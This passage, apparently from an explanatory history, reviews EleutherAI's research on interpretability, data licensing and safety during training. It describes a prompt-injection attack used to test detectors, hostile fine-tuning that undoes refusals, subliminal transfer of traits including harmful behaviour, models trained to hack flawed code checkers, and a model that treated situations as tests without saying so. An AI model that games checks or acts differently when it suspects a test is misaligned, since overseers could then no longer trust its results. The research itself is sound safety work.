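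The tuned lens was less impressive at detecting attacks. The team attacked Pythia 12B by adding a message to its test prompts that told it to ignore its instructions and print a wrong answer, then tried to detect the attack from how its predictions changed between layers. They scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attacked prompt above a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The tuned lens scored about 1 on five of nine tasks. But a simpler detector that used only the middle layer's activations scored 1 on those five and a sixth, and the tuned lens clearly beat it on only one task.

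Researchers have continued to use the original logit lens. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. They recovered the word with the logit lens and other tools, although methods that did not use the model's internal states also worked.

### Erasing a concept with LEACE

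Another way to test whether a model uses some information is to delete it and see what changes. Deletion could also make a system fairer, for example by stopping a classifier from using gender. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly when linear classifiers can no longer detect a concept in a model's activations. A linear classifier scores each class by a weighted sum of the activation's components plus a constant.

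A constant guess predicts a concept label as well as any linear classifier if and only if every component of the activation vector has zero covariance with the label, or equivalently, every class has the same mean activation. This theorem holds for every convex loss, including the usual training losses for classifiers.

One half of the proof uses the fact that, with a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss at that class's mean. If all the classes share one mean, the classifier can do no better than it would if every example were at that mean, where a constant guess is just as good. For the other half, the team showed that if a constant guess is already optimal for cross-entropy, a standard training loss, the class means must be equal.

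Many edits bring the covariance to zero. Replacing every activation with zeros would do it, but would destroy everything else too. LEACE is the affine edit that changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

W whitens the activations, meaning it rescales them to have equal variance in every direction. P projects onto the directions in which the whitened activations vary with the label, and W⁺ undoes the whitening.

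In an invented example, activations have two uncorrelated components with mean zero and variances of 4 and 1. Two equally common classes have labels −2 and 2, and their mean activations are (−1, −0.5) and (1, 0.5). The cross-covariance between activation and label is then (2, 1).

1. Whitening divides each component by its standard deviation, 2 or 1. The cross-covariance becomes (1, 1).
2. The matrix that projects onto the direction (1, 1) has 0.5 in all four places.
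3. Undoing the whitening gives M = W⁺PW, with rows (0.5, 1) and (0.25, 0.5).

The edit is r(x) = x − Mx. Since M leaves (2, 1) unchanged, the new cross-covariance is (2, 1) − (2, 1) = (0, 0). Both class means move to zero, and the average squared change is 2.5. Projecting the original activations onto the line at right angles to (2, 1) would also remove the covariance, but with an average squared change of 3.4.

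The team tested LEACE on short biographies processed by BERT, an older Google language model. After the edit, a linear classifier could only guess a person's gender, while accuracy at predicting their profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The profession classifier's accuracy gap between women and men fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when the team retrained the classifier on the edited activations. One likely reason is that LEACE makes the average activations for women and men equal across the whole dataset, but not within each profession.

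They also erased part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, at every layer of several language models. They fitted the edit for one layer and applied it before fitting the next. Pythia 12B's prediction loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits per byte, while erasing random directions raised it only to 0.63. The models clearly rely on the erased information. But guessing tokens from their overall frequency would give a loss of 2.66, so the edit probably disrupted more than grammar in Pythia 12B.

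The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. Two classes can have the same mean even if one forms a tight cluster and the other forms a ring around it. A nonlinear classifier or the later layers of a neural network could easily separate them. The team suspected that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can rank people by the erased attribute. Suppose one group always scores 0, while the other scores −1 two-thirds of the time and 2 otherwise. Both groups average 0, but if you pair one person from each group at random, the person from the first group scores higher two-thirds of the time.

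EleutherAI followed the paper with several mathematical notes on its blog. One note proved that, for yes-or-no concepts, edits along the direction between the two class means are worst-case optimal. This helps explain why adding that direction to a model's activations steers the model so effectively.

EleutherAI's note on "Oracle LEACE" described a smaller edit for when every input's correct label is available. With two equally common classes, it moves each class by half the difference between their means. In the example above, every activation shifts by (1, 0.5) in one direction or the other, a squared change of 1.25, half of what LEACE needs. But because the edit depends on the label, the edited data still contains information about it. In early experiments, networks trained from scratch on the edited data often became better at detecting the concept than networks trained on the original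 data. The note recommends ordinary LEACE for data that will be used to train networks from scratch.

EleutherAI's "Free Form LEACE" is not restricted to affine maps and needs no labels once fitted. It requires an estimate of the average label for every possible activation, which is hard to get in high dimensions, and the blog pointed only to a toy demonstration. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) extended erasure to quadratic information, which includes differences in spread as well as in means. They trained networks on edited image datasets to test whether the networks could still learn. LEACE consistently slowed learning, but quadratic erasure sometimes slowed it and sometimes sped it up.

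### Eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of recovering correct information from a capable model when people cannot trust its answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. They trained linear probes on easy questions with Alice, then tested them on hard questions with Bob. The best method recovered 75% of the AUROC gap between untruthful and truthful answers, so the activations often still indicated the correct answer when the output was wrong. Contrast consistent search, a method that needs almost no labels, looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one. It recovered 54% of the gap, but only 15% when trained on all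 the questions, as its inventors had intended. EleutherAI's post on VINC-S described an attempt to improve such methods by using some labels and encouraging similar scores for paraphrases, but called the empirical side "largely unsuccessful". Across all layers, the best settings had an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements. In 2025, the blog covered attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, whereas older probes average all the tokens or use only the last. According to EleutherAI's post, probes with eight attention heads mostly beat averaging on one collection of datasets, but on another they were not clearly better than using the last token.

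Researchers elsewhere had more success without labels by training the model itself instead of a probe. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained without human labels scored about as well as one trained with them. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

### Explaining millions of features automatically

A probe can find only a concept that someone has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns its own dictionary of features and rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few of them:

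x̂ = D TopK(Ex + e) + d

E turns the activation x into a much longer list of numbers, TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, and D adds up the corresponding feature directions to give the reconstruction x̂. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. What each feature means has to be worked out separately, and a set of SAEs for GPT-2 alone can have 1.5 million features.

In July 2024 EleutherAI released a program that has language models write and grade the explanations. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, did both in most of the experiments.

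To generate an explanation, the program collects passages that activate a feature and marks the tokens responsible, and the explaining model describes what the marked tokens have in common. In one example the marked phrases were "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", which are all idioms. Adding step-by-step reasoning, activation strengths and lists of the tokens that the feature makes more likely did not significantly improve scores. The choice of passages mattered more. Showing only the passages with the strongest activations produced explanations that were too narrow, and sampling from the whole range of activation strengths worked better.

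A good explanation should cover the passages that activate the feature and exclude those that don't. Take a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". "The word stop" is too broad an explanation, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. The program runs two tests:

- **Detection** gives the scoring model the explanation and whole passages, five at a time, and asks which ones activate the feature. The full test uses 50 passages that do, spread evenly from weak to strong activation, and 20 random ones that don't.
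- **Fuzzing** uses 70 passages that all activate the feature. The program marks the responsible tokens in 50 of them and other tokens in the remaining 20, and the scoring model must identify the correctly marked ones.

The post estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Most of the saving comes from scoring explanations by detection or fuzzing instead of simulation, in which a model predicts the feature's activation on every token and the program compares the predictions with the real values. Simulation used about 24,000 prompt tokens for five examples, while detection or fuzzing used 725. The post did not break down the $200,000, but its price list implies that simulating 1.5 million features with Claude would cost about $144,000, excluding the cost of writing explanations.

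The average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a 0.61 correlation with simulation scores. This suggests that detection and fuzzing measure something similar to simulation, though the scores often differ for individual features. The team did not treat simulation scores as ground truth, since simulation can give high scores to explanations that are too broad.

The post reported that the scoring model "utterly fails" to recognise wrongly marked passages in the fuzzing test, even though the program chose the wrong tokens at random. This is a serious weakness because fuzzing was supposed to catch explanations that name the right topic but the wrong words. The team also asked a model to write new passages from the explanations, and a significant share of the explanations produced text that did not activate the feature.

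Some features are also hard to explain from the text that activates them. One was active on unrelated function words and punctuation, but it made "she" and "her" more likely as the next word. The explaining model identified this effect only when given the list of tokens the feature promoted. Neither detection nor fuzzing can properly grade such an explanation, because both test when a feature is active, not what it does.

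### Different seeds, different features

Explaining every feature would be most useful if the features were the model's own basic parts. Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested whether they are in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, first released in January 2025. They trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then paired each feature in one SAE with its closest available counterpart in another, once using the encoder and once using the decoder. A feature counted as shared if both methods chose the same pair and the two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical.

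Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with 131,000 features trained on one part of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with about 33,000 features trained on Pythia 160M shared 42%. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it. An older SAE design without TopK was more consistent. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations, but not a complete list of the features a model "truly" uses.

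How useful sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are depends on the task. In a separate comparison on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, SAEs were not competitive at detecting concepts or steering the model. Simple methods such as the difference between class means did best at detection, and prompting did best at steering.

The features that recur across SAEs seem to matter most. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of the features were stable, appearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, appearing in at most 5%. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features mostly responded to rare surface patterns, such as word fragments.

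This is compatible with the 30% figure, since Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller model, a dictionary of only 16,384 features and a looser matching rule. It makes the figure less worrying, because the features that vary between runs contribute little individually. They are also not pure noise, since the unstable features from one SAE together covered much the same directions as those from another, in the way that different axes can describe the same plane. The team reproduced this effect with artificial data, but did not show that it accounts for every unstable feature in a real model.

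They also trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Some of the resulting features scored high on automated explanation tests, but very few reappeared when the team changed the seed. The ICML version of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* proposes checking whether features reappear across seeds as a practical filter for SAE research.

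## Training data and safety during training, 2025 and 2026

Most of EleutherAI's interpretability research starts from a finished model, but in 2025 and 2026 the institute also worked on training data and on detecting bad behaviour during training. By then its best-known dataset, the Pile, had run into legal trouble because its Books3 collection contained copyrighted books used without the rights holders' permission. EleutherAI was arguably more exposed than most companies because it had published its data. Anyone who downloaded the Pile got copies of the books, while a company that trains on the same books in private gives the public only a model. Authors could also use the published list of sources to look for their work.

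By June 2025 there had been dozens of lawsuits over training data. EleutherAI said in *The Common Pile v0.1* that the lawsuits had barely changed where developers get their text, but had made companies much more secretive about it. Researchers at some companies had told the group that they could not publish their work on data because of lawsuits. EleutherAI also said that OpenAI and others used to disclose a good deal, which slightly overstates their past openness, given how little OpenAI had said about GPT-3's data.

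Test scores are harder to trust when the training data is secret, because outsiders can't search it for leaked test questions. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* describes models trained on web text mixed with varying numbers of copies of MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. With even one copy, models reached a lower loss than the floor that scaling laws predict for clean data.

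### The Common Pile

EleutherAI and its partners spent two years assembling the Common Pile, a replacement for the Pile. It holds 8 terabytes of text, about nine times as much as its predecessor. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) drew the text from 30 sources, including research papers, code, books, encyclopedias, teaching materials and audio transcripts.

The team accepted only public-domain text and text under licences that meet the Open Knowledge Foundation's definition of "open", which requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and redistribute the work for any purpose. This excludes licences that ban commercial use, but a licence can still qualify if it requires people to share adapted versions on the same terms. No widely used licence mentions AI, but many grant very broad permission. The Creative Commons Attribution licence, for example, covers "all media and formats whether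 now known or hereafter created". The team consulted legal experts before settling its list.

Identifying a document's licence was harder. Reliable software exists for doing this with code, and the team used it to extract the openly licensed part of the Stack v2, a large public collection of programs. Automatic tools were not good enough for other material, so the team relied on metadata from trusted sources and manual checks. It also removed works that it suspected of having a "laundered" licence, meaning that someone had reposted another person's work under an open licence without the right to do so.

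Public-domain works have no licence to look up, copyright rules differ between countries, and often nothing proves that a particular document is free of copyright. Libraries can attach a machine-readable Public Domain Mark, but only a minority of works had one, and sometimes the only statement of a work's status was in a website's small print. The team still included almost 300,000 public-domain books that the Library of Congress and the Internet Archive had digitised.

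To see how good a model such text could produce, the team trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Comma v0.1-1T on 1 trillion tokens and Comma v0.1-2T on 2 trillion. Both performed about as well as models trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing, such as the 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2, both from 2023. As a reference for the best models of 2025, EleutherAI included Alibaba's Qwen 3, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 18 times as many as Comma v0.1-2T.

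A smaller experiment is better evidence about the data itself, because it kept the model size and the amount of training the same. The team trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The Common Pile beat three other collections of licensed text (KL3M, OLC and Common Corpus) and did about as well as the Pile and OSCAR, a web dataset. It did worse than FineWeb, a heavily filtered web dataset from Hugging Face. EleutherAI attributes this to FineWeb's far larger starting pool, which lets its creators discard more text. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Until licensed text performs as well as FineWeb, developers who want the best model for their money have a reason to keep using unlicensed text.

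The Common Pile does not settle the dispute over the Pile or over models already trained on it. Many open licences require credit to the author, and it is unclear how to do this for a model trained on millions of documents. The team also lacked openly licensed data for the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Many of the scanned books were processed with outdated text-recognition software, so EleutherAI hopes to process them again.

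### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

In the same announcement, EleutherAI criticised companies that warn about their models' knowledge of weapons but disclose nothing about how they filter their training data. It said there were no best practices for such filtering, but it also thought the harm from faked intimate images was far better documented than the harm from weapons information. Two months later, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) described the group's own filtering method.

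Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model to undo its trained refusals of dangerous requests, whereas a company that keeps its weights private can also control who uses the model. Earlier defences had generally not held up beyond a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, so the researchers tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. They built a multi-stage filter to remove text about dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses) and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

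The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them on text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, over ten times better than existing post-training defences. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. By contrast, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* strengthened the internal features linked to refusal, which made models harder to trick but worsened their performance on ordinary benchmarks.

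A determined attacker might still succeed by using much more text and computing power than the test did. The test used 300 million tokens, a thousandth of what each Pythia model was trained on. The researchers also measured "proxy" knowledge, which stands in for dangerous ability, so the results do not directly show how much harder it would be to cause harm.

The filter also failed when the missing information was in the prompt, for example because a search tool had found it. The filtered models could still read and reason about facts they had not learned in training. Filtering therefore does little against someone who already has the right documents, and the researchers recommend combining it with other defences. Developers also have to filter the data before training, so the method cannot help with models that are already public.

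A developer can publish a model's weights while leaving out one kind of knowledge, which gives EleutherAI a partial reply to critics of its 2021 case for open models. EleutherAI now lists safeguards that survive fine-tuning among its safety aims, and runs an Open-Weight Pretraining Safety Accelerator with FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation.

### Traits that get past a filter

Filtering training data by subject can miss text that passes on a trait without mentioning it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that broke a strict format, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. This made the student much more likely to choose owls as its favourite animal. Harmful behaviour spread in the same way, even after the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.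 Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano, an OpenAI model, affected another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. The researchers concluded that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model. The paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, a 2026 post in EleutherAI's *Research Notes*, contradicts that conclusion. In its experiments, preferences passed between models even when they differed in starting weights, data order, training text, size or architecture. The experiments also showed that passing on a preference and picking one up are separate abilities. These results are consistent with the theorem in the 2025 paper, which proves that a small enough training step on a teacher's output moves a student with the same starting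 weights towards the teacher. The theorem doesn't cover models with different starting weights.

Other experiments also found transfer between models, though they differ on what carries it. For *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, researchers had Google's Gemma 3 12B answer open-ended questions with a hidden fondness for something, such as New York City, and removed every reference to it. The remaining text still influenced Qwen3, OLMo2 and a smaller Gemma. But ordinary prose can carry associations that any model could learn, so this is weaker evidence than transfer through numbers. In small image classifiers, transfer occurred even when the student and teacher had different architectures, as long as their output layers were compatible.

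In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed models' stated favourite animals without using a teacher model. They trained the models on random numbers and left selected numbers out of the loss. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between training runs that differed only in seed and data order. So part of the signal seems specific to each model, as Cloud and colleagues thought. Still, a developer who trains on another model's output can't rely on using a different base model for protection. None of these experiments on language models transferred detailed factual knowledge, so they don't show that dangerous biological knowledge would get through the *Deep Ignorance* filter.

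### Catching reward hacking early

Cloud and colleagues warned that a student might pick up reward hacking in the same way. Reward hacking means scoring well on a training objective by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. It is a particular danger in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. EleutherAI wanted to detect reward hacking before it became established, so it needed a model that would learn to do this.

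EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test set of about 750 programming problems, each with a flawed checker that a model could fool and a secure one to detect this. The team built 26 kinds of flaw into the checkers and put hints in the problem descriptions. It trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters using many versions of reinforcement learning. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In the run shown in the post, many apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the flawed checker had missed.

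The team then switched to supervised fine-tuning. It trained the models on 371 examples of hacking and tested them on 13 kinds of flaw that were not in those examples. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that request, GPT-OSS hacked in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. EleutherAI chose GPT-OSS for the next study.

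In 2026 EleutherAI tried to estimate how often a model would hack while hacks were still too rare to observe. It used importance sampling, a standard method for measuring rare events. A second model, the donor, writes openings that tend to lead to hacks, and the model under study continues from them. Each resulting hack counts in proportion to how likely the studied model was to write that opening itself:

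p̂ = (1/m) Σ Eᵢ · p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)

Here m is the number of attempts, yᵢ is an opening, and p(yᵢ) and q(yᵢ) are its probabilities under the studied model and the donor. Eᵢ is 1 if the attempt ends in a hack and 0 if not.

For example, suppose the studied model writes a certain opening once in a million tries and hacks half the time afterwards, while the donor writes that opening once in ten tries. Among 1,000 openings from the donor, 100 are this one, and the studied model hacks after 50 of them. Each hack has a weight of 0.000001 / 0.1 = 0.00001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in two million. Finding one such hack directly would take about two million attempts.

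The estimate is only as good as the openings. EleutherAI's way of producing them, called reasoning interpolation, has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the studied model on problems followed directly by hacking solutions, with no reasoning in between. This copy is the donor.
2. Let the donor reason before it answers. About 34% of its answers still hacked, and the reasoning usually showed that this was deliberate.
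3. Give the studied model the first words of that reasoning and let it continue.

Because step 1 did not train the donor's reasoning, its wording should stay close to what the studied model would write. The donor's openings were indeed far more probable under the studied model. With 100-word openings from this donor, the studied model went on to hack 18.6% of the time at the first checkpoint, compared with 3.8% with openings from a Qwen donor and 0.9% with those from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

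Even so, the estimates were badly wrong early in training:

| Checkpoint | Estimated hack rate | Measured hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

Up to checkpoint 15, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. The formula is correct on average, but a sample that misses the most likely routes to a hack usually gives too low a figure. The later estimates above 100% are impossible as rates and show how much a few heavily weighted samples can distort the result. By then, hacks were so common that simply counting them worked better.

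The openings missed the main route to hacking because early hacks rarely began with a plan to cheat. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind hacks for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of 56 hacks contained no such word. At checkpoint 44, the figure was 16.7% of 192, and the first such word typically came 41% of the way through the reasoning. A word search can miss a plan phrased in other words, but the pattern suggests that many early hacks were accidents, in which innocent reasoning led to code that wrongly passed the checker. Openings about cheating cannot reproduce such accidents, so the method can't certify that a training run is safe or find the most likely hacks for developers to train away.

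The trend in the estimates was more useful. For 16 combinations of model and hack type, EleutherAI used the slope of the estimates over the first few checkpoints to predict which would eventually exceed a 10% hack rate. Reasoning interpolation ranked all six that did above all ten that didn't, for an AUROC of 1. Openings from the Qwen donor scored 0.82 and Claude's scored 0.52, about the same as guessing.

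A random ordering would get this right only about once in 8,000 tries, so luck is unlikely to explain the result. But the test was too easy, because eight of the ten negative cases came from a model trained on ordinary material with no hacks, and only two came from the hack-trained model. The method therefore mostly had to tell a model that was learning to hack from one that wasn't. In practice, a developer would need to predict what happens within a single reinforcement learning run, including kinds of hack that nobody had thought to monitor. EleutherAI had again used supervised fine-tuning, partly because its reinforcement learning software kept causing problems.

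The post also gives conflicting accounts of the studied model's training data. One passage describes a separate set of training hacks, and another says the team trained on the 611 test problems. The reported steps and epochs fit 611 problems better than the 674 in the separate set, but they do not establish which account is correct. Because the model may have been trained on the test problems, the study is not good evidence that hacking spread to unfamiliar problems.

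### Putting activations into words

A model's written reasoning does not always show the cause of its behaviour, so some researchers try to read its activations instead. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly require the description to be true. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found signs that the model was treating some situations as tests without saying so.

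*Investigating the Stability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, another of EleutherAI's 2026 research notes, tests whether the descriptions hold up when researchers change the training seed, paraphrase the text or make targeted edits to it. The seed is worth checking because Paulo and Belrose found that sparse autoencoders learn different features from different seeds. Stable descriptions could still be inaccurate, and outside tests on Qwen2.5-7B give reason to doubt their accuracy. An autoencoder whose training started from deliberately false descriptions still recovered 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for a normal one, although only 0.7% of its claims about the text were plausible. For the normal one, 7.6% of claims were plausible, down from 21% before reinforcement learning. Anthropic's much larger version did better, with 64% of its claims about a text's theme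 judged plausible but only 24% of those about details. The descriptions may suggest what to investigate, but a developer would need other evidence before acting on one.

### The summer programme

Three participants in the Summer of Open AI Research (SOAR) wrote the note on natural language autoencoders. EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research* describes a five-week online programme in which people with little research experience work under a mentor. The programme grew out of a conversation in the Discord server's off-topic channel about newcomers who wanted to contribute but had no obvious way to start.

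The organisers ran the first edition in August 2025 at short notice and with no budget. EleutherAI says they expected about 100 applications and received more than 500. They accepted 142 people for 12 projects. Two projects stopped after the first week, but 99 participants (about 70%) were still active at the end. That is high for a group whose early projects often suffered when volunteers left, though five weeks is a much shorter commitment than building a large model. Some participants carried on for months afterwards, and workshops accepted at least four papers, on subjects from piano music to the spatial reasoning of models that process images. Most of the participants who worked on these papers had not published before.
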